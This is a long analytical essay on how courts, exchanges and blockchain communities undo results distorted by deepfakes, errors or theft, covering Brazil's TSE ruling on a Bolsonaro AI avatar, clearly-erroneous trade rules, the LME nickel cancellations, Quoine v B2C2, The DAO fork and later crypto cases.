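In July 2026, the convention that launched Senator Flávio Bolsonaro's presidential campaign played a 46-second video of an AI avatar of his father, former president Jair Bolsonaro. The elder Bolsonaro was under house arrest, serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt, and was barred from speaking in public. *Brazil banned Bolsonaro from speaking. His AI avatar spoke anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports that the avatar told the crowd it was a simulation before it began to campaign. President Lula's coalition complained to Brazil's electoral court, the TSE. Flávio Bolsonaro's side replied that a clearly labelled simulation is not a deepfake, according to *Brazil is defining what a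 deepfake is, five weeks before it votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On 1 September 2026, the TSE decided by four votes to three not to punish Flávio Bolsonaro. He risked only a fine, not his candidacy, as TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) reports. Nunes Marques, who had returned Francischini's seat in 2022 and was now president of the TSE, wrote the leading opinion. The majority held that the video was not campaign advertising, because the convention was a private party event held before the official campaign.

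The three dissenters accepted that the video might have been lawful inside the hall, but argued that it stopped being lawful once it was streamed live on social media, according to Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026). Theirs is the better argument, because a broadcast that any voter can watch has the same effect as an advertisement, whatever the occasion. The early date could not have been decisive by itself either, because in August the TSE (2026) had unanimously upheld an interim order under the AI rules over a video about Flávio Bolsonaro that a federal deputy had posted in June.

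AP's *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that the court adopted a narrower definition for future cases in a separate five-to-two vote. The content must be synthetic, create or alter a person's image or voice, and be realistic enough to confuse voters. Caricatures and stylised avatars fall outside the definition. Leitão's lawyers had argued that his video was crude and obviously a joke. The court treated that argument as irrelevant in May, but would have to consider it under the new definition.

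The realism requirement focuses the rule more closely on deception, because a cartoon deceives nobody. But it also gives each judge more to decide, and a lifelike avatar that says it is AI is still a difficult case. The majority did not have to decide whether such a disclosure made the convention video lawful, because it did not consider the video advertising.

More than 50 pending cases could depend on the new definition, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes* (2026). They included videos that simulated political endorsements and reports of nonexistent polls. No removal over a deepfake is yet known from the 4 October election, but it is too early to conclude much, since Francischini lost his seat only after three years.

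### Removing a candidate for what others did

A fake can benefit a candidate who had nothing to do with it. Suppose a supporter makes a deepfake in which a popular bishop endorses a woman standing for the city council, and she learns of it only after she has won. Under Article 22 she could lose the seat for having benefited, but she would not become ineligible, because she took no part. A rival could also make such a video to get her removed. The influencer campaign in Romania showed that it can be hard to tell whom a campaign was meant to help.

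People usually defend this rule by saying that nobody, innocent or not, is entitled to an office won by fraud. That argument is persuasive only if the fraud won the office, which a test based on gravity does not establish. The lack of proof matters less when the candidate organised the deception, because removal is also a punishment. But before removing an innocent candidate, a court should at least require evidence that the fake probably made the difference. This would bring back the outcome test and the problem of measuring persuasion.

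The remedy is also of little use when a fake harms one candidate without clearly helping another. If a deepfake ruins a council candidate's chances the night before the vote, her supporters may split among 30 rivals, none of whom made the video or gained more than a few votes. Removing any of them would be unfair and would not give her the seat. If an anonymous account posted the video, there may be nobody to punish.

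### The power it gives to judges

Removal cancels votes that people cast honestly. Most of Francischini's 427,749 voters had probably chosen him before he went on air, but the recalculation excluded all their votes. Annulling an election at least lets such voters vote again, whereas those in Paraná lost their representative and had no say in who replaced him.

The TSE, the court that decides whether to remove a winner, has unusually wide powers. It writes the rules on deepfakes, interprets them and decides who has broken them. Its seven members split four to three over the Bolsonaro avatar, and they changed the meaning of "deepfake" less than five weeks before a presidential election. "Gravity" has no numerical threshold, so the losing side can easily suspect that a judge's politics decided the case. Jair Bolsonaro called the removal of Francischini, one of his supporters, a "violence against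 democracy" and said the broadcast had influenced nothing, according to O Popular's *Foi um estupro do TSE, diz Bolsonaro sobre cassação de deputado*.

Brazil's procedure gives candidates better protection than Romania gave Georgescu, whom the authorities excluded from the rerun based on a ruling made without hearing him. Francischini knew the charges, called witnesses, won in the first court and had a further appeal after he lost in the second. But this process took so long that when the TSE removed him, his replacements had little more than a year of the four-year term left to serve.

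## When exchanges cancel trades and when they let them stand

A US stock exchange usually decides within half an hour whether to cancel a trade, whereas Brazil's courts took three years to remove Francischini from office. Exchanges can act quickly because their officials mostly compare the trade's price with a reference price and don't investigate what the traders believed or who misled them. Someone who sold shares because of a convincing fake therefore has little chance of undoing the sale.

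### How a US exchange cancels a trade

American exchanges may cancel a trade that is "clearly erroneous". IEX's *Clearly Erroneous Rule* defines this as an obvious error in a term of the trade, such as the price, the number of shares or the identity of the security. In a typical case, a trader types $41 instead of $14. IEX is one of the smaller exchanges, but its rule closely resembles those of the others.

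The broker that entered the mistaken order has 30 minutes to request a review in writing and must give the facts behind the request. The exchange notifies the other side. An exchange official then compares the trade with a reference price, normally the stock's last sale price on any US market before the disputed trade. If the difference reaches a set percentage, the official declares the trade void. The official usually decides within 30 minutes of the request, and at the latest before regular trading opens the next day.

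| Reference price | Threshold outside regular hours | Threshold in regular hours, for stocks without price bands |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 20% | 10% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 10% | 5% |
| Over $50 | 6% | 3% |

Suppose a share last traded at $40, and a broker mistakenly pays $46 for it at 8 a.m., before regular trading begins. The threshold is 10% above the last price, or $44, so an official can cancel the trade if the broker asks by 8:30. If the broker had paid $43, the trade would normally stand. For extreme prices, here those above $52, the exchange may accept a request up to an hour after the trade.

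The threshold rises to 30% when 20 or more securities are involved within five minutes. Steep falls in that many stocks suggest a market-wide event, whereas a typing error may well explain a steep fall in just one.

Either side can appeal within 30 minutes to a panel made up of the exchange's chief regulatory officer, or a delegate, and representatives of two member firms. A firm that appeals and loses pays $500. When several exchanges jointly cancel a very large number of trades, nobody can appeal, because traders need to know at once which trades count. Many shares also trade off the exchanges. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, generally follows the exchanges' decisions for those trades, according to its *Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*.

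During regular trading hours, exchanges now seldom need to cancel trades. Since 2013 they have used price bands, which block trades too far above or below a stock's recent price and trigger a short pause in trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Chicago, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2022), published by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, describes a rule change under which nearly all trades inside the bands stand. NYSE Chicago argued that blocking a bad trade protects investors better than cancelling it later, and that traders need to know their trades won't be cancelled.

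One of the remaining exceptions covers a wrong reference price. The notice gives the example of a company that combines every ten of its shares into one. The old shares closed at $5, so a new one should be worth about $50. If trading mistakenly opens at $5, the bands will run from $4.50 to $5.50, and people could sell within them at about a tenth of the right price. An official can substitute $50 as the reference price and cancel those trades. The official can calculate that figure from the old closing price and the ten-to-one ratio, without having to estimate what the shares are worth.

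### The flash crash of 2010

The price bands are a response to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Automated trading played a large part in it, but modern AI did not. According to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American futures and stock market regulators, about 14% of securities fell by more than 10%, some to a single cent. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, went from nearly $40 to one cent and back in seconds.

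Market makers, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell shares, had to keep some offer open at all times. Many had in effect withdrawn by leaving only a "stub quote", a placeholder bid so low that they never expected anyone to accept it. When the serious buyers disappeared, orders to sell Accenture shares at any price were filled at these bids, although nobody had decided that the company was worthless.

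After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices 60% or more away from the last price at or before 2:40. They cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, involving shares worth $212.4 million at their 2:40 prices. Exchanges typically used a threshold of 10% to 20% for errors that affected only one or a few stocks.

Some holders of Vanguard's Total Stock Market fund sold at 15 cents a share that afternoon, and the exchanges cancelled those sales. Financial Advisor's *Herds and Bubbles* describes another holder, Gary Pinder, who had placed an order to sell automatically if the price fell to $49.17. The price fell so fast that a computer sold his shares at $41.15, before the fund rebounded to $57.71. His loss was far short of 60%, so the sale stood. Procter & Gamble traded at its low of $39.37 for only a few seconds, but sales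 at that price also stood because it was 36% below the price at 2:40.

Many other sellers were in Pinder's position. The CFTC and SEC grouped trades in exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of securities that trade like a single share, by the size of the loss. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., 11,080 of these trades were at least 60% below the 2:40 price. Another 21,661 were between 10% and 60% below it, and these stood. If each of them was priced at the middle of its ten-point range, these sellers received about $64 million less than they would have at 2:40. Part of that reflects the general fall in the market, but it is still a large sum to leave uncorrected.

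A fixed cutoff also gives nearly identical trades opposite outcomes. If a fund was at $50 at 2:40, a sale at $20.01 stood, so the seller lost $29.99 a share and the buyer kept a bargain. The exchanges cancelled a sale at $20, so the seller got the shares back and the buyer lost the bargain.

Some buyers could end up worse off than if they had never traded. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 shares of this fund at $19 and sold them a few minutes later at $45. The exchanges cancel the purchase, because $19 is more than 60% below $50, but the sale stands. The trader now owes 1,000 shares and has to buy them at about $50, which turns a $26,000 profit into a $5,000 loss. Smith reports in *Will Flash Crash Trades Stand?* that bargain hunters were "seething" and that investors could not appeal.

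Cancellations affect more than the traders who lost money, because a falling market needs buyers. WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain* pointed out that firms which buy during a crash, and so help to stop it, risk having the exchanges cancel those purchases. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds that firms weighed this risk, among other factors, after their trading systems shut down automatically that afternoon. A lower threshold would have helped Pinder, but it would also have made buying at $41 riskier, and a buyer at that price helped the market in a way that a one-cent placeholder bid did not. There is therefore a good case for a high threshold, although nobody could have known in advance that it would be 60%. Later rules replaced that figure with the published thresholds.

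The exchanges cancelled these trades without knowing what had caused the crash. Five years later, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the futures market that day by placing large orders that he intended to withdraw. He pleaded guilty in 2016. By then the trades had long been settled, and the authorities sought to recover his profits instead of reopening the trades.

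### The cancelled nickel trades of 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) went much further than the American exchanges when it cancelled a whole morning's nickel trades on 8 March 2022. The traders had made no obvious error; the LME's systems rejected orders at unusual prices unless the people involved confirmed they were intentional. The decision to cancel did not depend on a finding of manipulation, and the case did not involve AI.

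Godell's *Everyone loses as London's High Court rules for LME in nickel case* (2023) traces the crisis to one participant's enormous bet that the price of nickel would fall. Freshfields' *The English Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of LME nickel crisis claims* reports that the price rose 69% on 7 March and more than 100% early the next morning. The price passed $100,000 a tonne. The LME suspended nickel trading at 8:15 and announced at 12:05 that it was cancelling every nickel trade made since midnight. The High Court's *Elliott Associates v The London Metal Exchange* (2023) values the cancelled trades at about $12 billion.

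The LME cancelled the trades because it feared that several firms would default. Its clearing house, LME Clear, acts as the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so it has to pay if either side cannot. It protects itself by collecting deposits, called margin, which increase when the price moves against a trader. With nickel at $100,000, firms that had bet on a fall would have owed huge additional deposits at short notice. Cancelling the trades allowed LME Clear to return to the previous day's prices.

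Those who had sold at the high prices bore the cost. Elliott Associates, an American hedge fund, and a related fund claimed about $456 million in lost profits, and the trading firm Jane Street claimed about $15 million. Jane Street argued that markets depend on confidence that "trades entered in good faith are respected" (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*).

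Neither firm could bring an ordinary claim for damages. British law protects the LME from such claims when it acts as a regulator, except under the Human Rights Act, as Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024) explains. Both firms therefore argued that the LME had acted unlawfully and had taken their property, namely their rights under the cancelled trades.

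The High Court rejected both claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision the following October in *Elliott Associates v The London Metal Exchange* (2024). The LME's rules, which every trader had to accept, allowed it to cancel a trade where it "considers it appropriate". City AM's *Elliott's appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* (2024) reports that the court also held that the LME was legally required to have such a power for extreme price movements. According to the law firm Watson Farley & Williams, the court further found that the situation was too urgent for an open meeting, that market participants had had an opportunity to make representations, and that the LME's decision was rational.

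Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* reports that the judges accepted that Elliott's agreements had "clear economic value" and counted as property. But Elliott's rights had always been subject to the LME's power to cancel, so the LME did not infringe them by using that power. On this reasoning, a trader's profit in any such market is conditional on the exchange not cancelling the trade.

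The rulings settled whether the LME was allowed to cancel the trades, but not whether cancelling them was fair. The LME had a large stake in the decision, because it and its clearing house are commercial companies and a wave of defaults would have hit the clearing house first. Cancelling the trades also rescued traders whose losing bets had helped cause the crisis, at the expense of traders who had bet correctly. The best defence of the decision is that Elliott's profits depended on a clearing house that could pay them. If the clearing house had failed, Elliott might have lost much of the money anyway, and many people who had never traded nickel might have lost money too.

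In March 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, fined the LME £9.2 million for inadequate controls. It found that only junior staff were managing the price limits overnight, and that they lacked the training to recognise a disorderly market and call for help. The fine was for letting the price run out of control, and it did not reverse the cancellation. None of the money went to Elliott or Jane Street.

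### Quoine v B2C2: a platform without the power to cancel

Quoine, a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange, also cancelled trades in April 2017. Those trades looked much more like mistakes, but Quoine lost in court. Its terms said that a completed order was irreversible.

Quoine had failed to make some routine changes to its systems, and the program that normally supplied most of the offers on its platform stopped working. With few offers left, the platform's software wrongly classified two customers who had borrowed to trade as unable to cover their loans. It automatically sold their bitcoin to buy ether, another cryptocurrency. The only offers available came from B2C2, a trading firm that had set its program to sell ether at 10 bitcoin each if it lacked market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12.

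Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won at trial and again before the Singapore Court of Appeal in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* (2021) notes that B2C2 won even though its windfall came from a catastrophic fault in the platform's software.

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. A court can sometimes set aside a contract if one side was mistaken about something fundamental and the other knew, or ought to have known, and took advantage. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, the trial court accepted that the two customers had honestly believed the platform would protect them from trades at such prices. But nobody at B2C2 had been watching when the programs made the contracts, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

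The Singapore courts looked to the knowledge of the person who wrote B2C2's program. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, a court must consider whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and whether the programmer acted to exploit that mistake. The trial court had considered what he knew when he wrote the program. The Court of Appeal extended the period to the formation of the contract, so a programmer who learns of a fault and leaves the program running to profit from it cannot rely on having been unaware of it earlier.

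B2C2's programmer had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin mainly to protect the firm if the market data failed, and had not foreseen this chain of faults. The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the platform would work properly, but had not been mistaken about the terms of the trades.

Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) records that four judges formed the majority, while the fifth, Lord Mance, would have allowed the reversal. He reasoned that an honest trader who learned of the trades would have thought something had gone badly wrong. This test is close to the American exchanges' idea of an obvious error, and it suits automated trading better than the majority's approach, because no programmer can foresee every fault. But the majority's decision held Quoine to its promise. A platform that wants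 the power to cancel trades can write it into its terms, as the LME had done, and customers can then decide whether to accept it.

The programs in this case were deterministic, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input, so the programmer's intentions were a reasonable guide to what they did. That would be less true of a trading system built on machine learning, which may adopt a strategy that nobody chose. Its operator might not know about a particular offer until after the trade.

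Although Quoine's reversal of the trades was unlawful, B2C2 did not get the bitcoin back. Its price had risen enormously by the time of the trial, and the judge thought it would be too harsh to make Quoine hand it over, so B2C2 was left with a right to damages.

### Trades made on false news

The mistakes in these disputes involved faulty prices or failing systems. When traders have reacted to false news, US exchanges have generally let the trades stand.

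On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about 1% and recovered within minutes. Writing the post did not require AI, but some automated trading systems probably sold in response to it.

On 22 May 2023, a picture probably made with AI that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, helped by an account posing as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500 dipped by about 0.3% and soon recovered. The local fire department confirmed that there had been no explosion. Nobody has established that whoever made the image meant to move the market.

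A much larger move followed reports on 7 April 2025 that President Donald Trump was considering a 90-day pause in his new tariffs. The claim apparently began as a garbled version of a television interview, and there is no sign that AI was involved. It spread on social media, and the broadcaster CNBC and the news agency Reuters repeated it. The S&P 500, which had been sharply down, briefly rose more than 3% above its previous close, then fell back when the White House called the report fake. Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries.

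The first two moves were far below the thresholds for cancelling a trade. In 2025, the price bands were in force and kept each trade close to the last one, as designed. They don't protect against a false belief that many traders share. Suppose a deepfake of a chief executive admitting to fraud takes a company's shares from $40 to $30 during regular hours. Trading may pause several times on the way down, and each pause gives the company a few minutes to deny the story. But the bands follow the price, so the sales at $38, $35 and $31 would normally stand.

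The same deepfake might have a different result at 6 p.m. A sale at $30 would be 25% below the last price before the fake appeared, well past the 10% threshold that applies outside regular hours. But IEX lets its officials consider news and, in some circumstances, choose a different reference price. An official who believed the video would probably see $30 as a sensible reaction to it, so the decision could depend on whether someone exposed the fake within about half an hour.

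### Why a false price is easier to correct than a false belief

An exchange can recognise most pricing faults from its own records. The sale of Accenture shares for a cent looks wrong beside the prices before and after it, whatever the seller's reasons. But a sale prompted by a deepfake looks like any other, so to identify it the exchange would need to know that the seller had seen the deepfake, believed it and would otherwise have kept the shares. Courts face the same difficulty with manipulated voters, but an exchange has only minutes to resolve it and millions of trades to check.

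Cancelling every trade made while the fake was circulating would avoid that inquiry, but it would also undo trades by people who had never heard of the video, such as someone selling to pay for a house. It would also undo trades by people who recognised the fake and bought, even though their buying would have helped the price recover. The LME cancelled every trade over several hours to prevent a chain of defaults, but a brief fall of 1% poses no such danger.

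There is also no agreed price to return to after a false report. The right price after a share merger can be calculated, but the obvious choice after a false report is the price just before it, and real news keeps arriving in the meantime. Someone who bought at the top of the rally caused by the false tariff report on 7 April 2025 was ahead by the close on 9 April, after the real announcement, so cancelling the purchase would have taken away that buyer's profit.

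A right to cancel could also reward the manipulators it was meant to deter, because a trader could release a fake to escape a losing position. Traders would also have less reason to check a startling report before acting on it if they could expect the exchange to cancel the resulting trades.

American rules contain one narrow exception for mistaken beliefs. If trades over one or more days all rest on the same "fundamentally incorrect or grossly misinterpreted issuance information", and this causes a severe error in the price, an exchange official must cancel them all, even if the price was off by only a small percentage. Issuance information concerns the security itself, such as how many shares a company has issued, so official documents can usually show both the error and the right value. A fake video of an explosion would not qualify. The exception ends at settlement, which for US shares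 now comes one business day after the trade.

The strongest objection to cancelling a trade is that the other party is usually innocent, but this doesn't apply when the manipulator is the buyer. Under the test in the Quoine case, someone who released a deepfake and set a program to buy from panicking sellers would plainly know that the sellers were mistaken, and having used a program would be no defence. But buyers and sellers on a stock exchange are anonymous, and investigators may need months to connect an account to a video. By then the shares will have been resold many times, and the manipulator's profit will be much easier to recover than the shares.

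## Reversing a digital ledger: The DAO and later cases

A stock exchange can cancel a trade because its rules let an official amend the record, whereas a blockchain is a ledger built so that no single official can amend it. Many computers, called nodes, each keep a copy of the ledger. Miners or validators, depending on the network, add new entries in batches called blocks. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so if anyone alters an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match and the other nodes reject the altered copy. An owner makes a payment by signing it with a secret key.

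If the recipient won't send the money back, the people who run the network can return it only by installing software with different rules. A change that is incompatible with the old software is called a hard fork. As *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) explains, a hard fork can leave two versions of the blockchain running side by side, and users of one cannot interact with users of the other. Anyone proposing a reversal must therefore persuade most of the network to adopt it, and cannot force the rest to follow.

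### The theft from The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum, the blockchain whose currency is ether. Investors bought tokens that let them vote on what to finance. A smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain) held their money. The fund raised about $150 million, according to Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024).

On 17 June 2016, an unknown attacker exploited a flaw in the program. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares the flaw to a cash machine that hands over money before deducting it from the account. The attacker repeatedly requested the same money before the program updated the balance. A report in the AI Incident Database puts the loss at 3.6 million ether, about a third of the fund, then worth $50 million to $60 million. The theft did not involve AI.

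The attacker could not spend the ether at once. The flaw was in a feature that let investors leave by moving their share into a new "child" fund, and The DAO's rules locked money there for 27 days. The lock would have ended in mid-July, but cryptonewz (2016) gives 27 July as the date when the attacker could have withdrawn and sold the ether. Meanwhile, friendly hackers moved much of the remaining ether out of The DAO to protect it.

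Ethereum's developers first considered a milder remedy. In *DAO Wars*, Szilágyi (2016) asked the community about a "soft fork", a compatible change under which miners would have refused to process withdrawals.

The proposed soft fork would have frozen The DAO and every fund split from it, not only the attacker's. Developers dropped the idea after researchers found that it would let attackers clog the network cheaply.

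### Moving balances without rewinding the ledger

*To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) set out the replacement plan. The developers listed The DAO, its child funds and their associated accounts. At block 1,920,000, the new software would move all the ether in those accounts to a refund contract, from which token holders could withdraw one ether for every 100 DAO tokens they handed in.

The fork took effect on 20 July. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that an "irregular state change" had moved about 12 million ether, including the money that the friendly hackers had rescued. The change was irregular because no owner had signed the transfer. CoinDesk's *DAO stakeholders begin withdrawing their ethers* reported 1,188 withdrawals in the first six hours, which removed about 43% of the funds in the refund contract.

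The fork changed balances on Ethereum without rewinding the chain to 17 June. *The Impact of Blockchain Governance on Network Scaling* (2026) describes it as a rewrite of the chain's state, which is accurate if "state" means the current balances. The old blocks still record the theft, and the 33 days of unrelated payments that followed it remained valid. If someone had sold a laptop for ether on 1 July, a full rewind would have returned the ether to the buyer, who would also have kept the laptop. The fork left such sales alone, as the principle of minimum interference requires.

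The developers could reverse the DAO theft because the stolen ether was still in accounts anyone could identify. If the attacker had sold it to thousands of people, the developers would have had to take it from innocent buyers or leave it with them.

Even so, the refund went to whoever held the DAO tokens, who was not always the person who had lost money. An investor who had sold tokens cheaply in the panic got nothing more, and the buyer made a profit.

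### How much support the fork had

Ether holders could vote on the fork through a website called Carbonvote, which weighted each vote by the amount of ether behind it. More than 85% of the votes were in favour, according to *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022). But Buterin (2017), in *Blockchain Governance Considerations*, put turnout at 4.5%, so the votes in favour represented about 4% of all ether, much of it from large holders. *Blockchain Technology Overview* says that a clear majority of users agreed to the fork, but the vote alone cannot establish that.

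Wilcke's team used the vote to choose the default setting in Geth, a widely used Ethereum program, but anyone could still choose the other setting. About 85% of miners worked on the new version once it started. That is better evidence of support than the vote, but miners had a reason to follow whichever version they expected others to use, and many people accept a default without thinking.

Those who objected kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic. In their declaration of independence, its supporters wrote that "the blockchain represents absolute truth" and promised a ledger free from third-party interference, according to Ethereum Classic's technical documentation. Everyone who owned ether before the fork now had the same amount on both versions. The attacker lost the stolen ether on the new version but kept it on the old one, where it still had a market price.

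Because both outcomes continued after the split, dissenters could choose which one to value, which voters and shareholders can rarely do after a disputed result. But someone could also copy a payment from one version and repeat it on the other unless the owner took precautions. The Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports the network's development, backed the new version but did not oppose the old one, as Buterin wrote in *Onward from the Hard Fork*.

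### Sui and the stolen Cetus funds

On 22 May 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, a trading service on the Sui blockchain, by exploiting its code. This theft is not known to have involved AI either. The attacker moved roughly $61 million to Ethereum, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. Sui's validators then froze the other $162 million by refusing to process transactions from the attacker's two accounts.

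A freeze keeps money from the thief but does not return it to the victims. Cetus asked for a vote on a software upgrade that would move the frozen funds without the attacker's signature. According to Sui Foundation's *Cetus incident response onchain community vote*, only validators could vote, and each vote was weighted by the validator's stake, the coins that it and its supporters had committed to it. To pass, the proposal needed validators with more than half of the stake to vote yes or no, and more yes votes than no votes by stake.

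The vote began on 27 May and ended two days later with 90.9% of the stake in favour. Another 1.5% abstained and 7.2% did not vote, according to Coinlive, which leaves about 0.4% against.

The Cetus vote's much higher turnout is not directly comparable with The DAO's 4.5%, because it included the stake of Sui holders who ignored the vote. Their stake still added weight to the choice of the validator holding it, whereas Carbonvote counted only ether holders who took part. Sui holders who disagreed with their validator could move their stake to another, but they had only a couple of days to notice and do so.

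The upgrade let a designated address act as the attacker's accounts for only two transactions, both specified in advance. The money went to a wallet with six keys, two each for Cetus, the Sui Foundation and the security auditor OtterSec. Any payment required four of the keys. Cetus used its reserves and a loan from the foundation to cover the money that had already left Sui.

The foundation sensibly excluded its own stake from the vote to stay neutral, but it was also lending Cetus money and had an interest in the service's recovery. More importantly, the validators had frozen the accounts before anyone voted, so their power to do so did not come from the vote. They used it against an obvious thief, but enough validators acting together could refuse payments from anyone else, which meant that Sui users' control of their own money depended partly on the validators' restraint.

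### Freezing first and deciding later

Other blockchains have such a power too. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) cites a scan of 166 blockchains that found active functions for freezing funds in 16 and the potential to add them easily in another 19. The paper's own study covers 705 incidents since 2016. An emergency power could in theory have helped in 601 of these, and somebody used one in 130.

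The study also found that, in 52 well-documented cases, a small group with special keys typically took about 30 minutes to stop an attack, an appointed council took 60 to 90 minutes, and a whole community took days or weeks. This favours letting a small group freeze money briefly while a larger group decides who should have it. The DAO's 27-day lock had this effect by accident, because it held the money while the community decided what to do.

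A freeze can also fail. In November 2025, the operators of the Sonic blockchain froze a suspected attacker's accounts within two hours. The attacker used signed permissions to move money through a second account that was not frozen, so 78.5% of the funds were lost.

When the Flow blockchain was attacked in December 2025, its validators halted the whole network but did not roll back the ledger. They restricted 1,060 accounts, fewer than 0.01% of the total, and a governance council destroyed the counterfeit tokens that the attacker had created. Everyone else's transactions stood. The halt delayed people who had nothing to do with the attack, but they lost no money.

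### The Binance theft of 2026

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported in November that, according to Binance's investigation, the attackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. Security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The case therefore combines deception of people with the misuse of an AI system that belonged to Binance, not the attackers.

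Binance restored its customers' balances by replacing the stolen coins, so it did not need to change a blockchain. A customer's balance on an exchange is an entry in the company's books that records a promise to hand over coins on request. The company can keep that promise with other coins of the same kind.

IBTimes UK's *'User Funds Are Safe!'* (2026) reported on 30 October that Binance had suspended withdrawals and said that customers' funds were safe. Binance reopened withdrawals for some assets on 1 November. Two days later it said that it had replaced 95% of the lost assets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Records $4.72 Billion in Net Withdrawals After Reopening* (2026). By then, customers had withdrawn a net $4.72 billion, about 3% of the assets on the platform. Cabral's *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* (2026) reported that the freeze ended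 on 27 November, when Binance described customers' assets as fully backed.

"Recovery" in that headline refers to the customers' balances, and most of the stolen coins were harder to get back. EconoTimes cites an estimate by the analysis firm Elliptic that the attackers still controlled about $3.28 billion in early November. They may have sold some of the other $3 billion, so it had not necessarily returned to Binance.

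The company bore the direct loss. Customers got their money back, but some waited about four weeks for access, which could be costly for anyone who needed to sell or pay a bill. They may also have less protection next time. Brooks (2026) reports in *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* that the exchange's emergency fund held about $500 million in early December, less than a tenth of what the thieves had taken.

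### A disputed bet that Polymarket let stand

On Polymarket, people bet on events by buying contracts that pay $1 if they are right and nothing if they are wrong. In March 2025, one market took bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. About $7 million had gone into it. The price of a "yes" contract rose from 9 cents to $1 between 24 and 25 March, and the market paid out as "yes", although the two countries did not sign a deal until 30 April. Someone who had paid 91 cents for a "no" contract, hoping to gain nine cents, lost the full 91 cents.

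A blockchain cannot detect whether governments have signed a deal, so Polymarket relied on a separate system, UMA, to settle the question. Malwa (2025), in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, explains that anyone could propose an answer by putting up a $750 deposit, and anyone else could challenge it. If the dispute continued, holders of UMA's tokens voted. One of the five largest voters, an account with about 1.3 million tokens, backed "yes".

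Critics called this manipulation, and *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, from Web3 Is Going Just Great, presents their account. UMA's supporters replied that the system had worked as intended. No one has shown that AI was involved.

The vote was wrong on the facts, but the evidence does not establish that it was corrupt. cryptonewz's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) estimates that the tokens would have cost more than $2 million, while the market's biggest winner made about $55,000. The account had also been buying tokens for over a year. But voters keep their tokens after voting, so a dishonest vote costs them only whatever value the tokens lose, and a manipulator could spread bets over several accounts.

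Polymarket admitted that the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users and our clarification", but refused refunds because it did not consider this a "market failure". Very few results would count as failures if one that contradicts the operator's own written guidance does not. The company had a fair point about finality, since token holders' votes would mean little if it overruled them whenever it disagreed. A platform that reverses completed trades without a clear right to do so may also be sued, as Quoine was. But neither argument prevented Polymarket from paying the losing side out of its own funds and letting the winners keep their money.

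Such disputes are uncommon. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 challenges to 159,447 proposed answers on Polymarket, or about 1%. But the sums can be large. DL News mentions complaints over a $120 million market on whether the United States would ban TikTok, and a market that size could make it worthwhile to buy many votes. *SoK* (2025), a study of prediction markets, suggests secret ballots, appeals to larger panels and, as a last resort, an administrator who can overrule a defective vote. These safeguards work best before the payout, because afterwards winners can take their money and leave.

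### Code, theft and precedent

The DAO's program allowed the attacker's withdrawals, but its investors had not agreed to them. They had put money into a fund and had not offered it to whoever first found a bug. Some defenders of the old Ethereum record argued that "code is law", so the attacker broke no rule. That argument confuses what a program permits with what its users agreed to. The Singapore judges in the Quoine case also looked beyond what the code permitted, asking whether a programmer had knowingly set out to exploit the other side's mistake, as The DAO's attacker plainly had.

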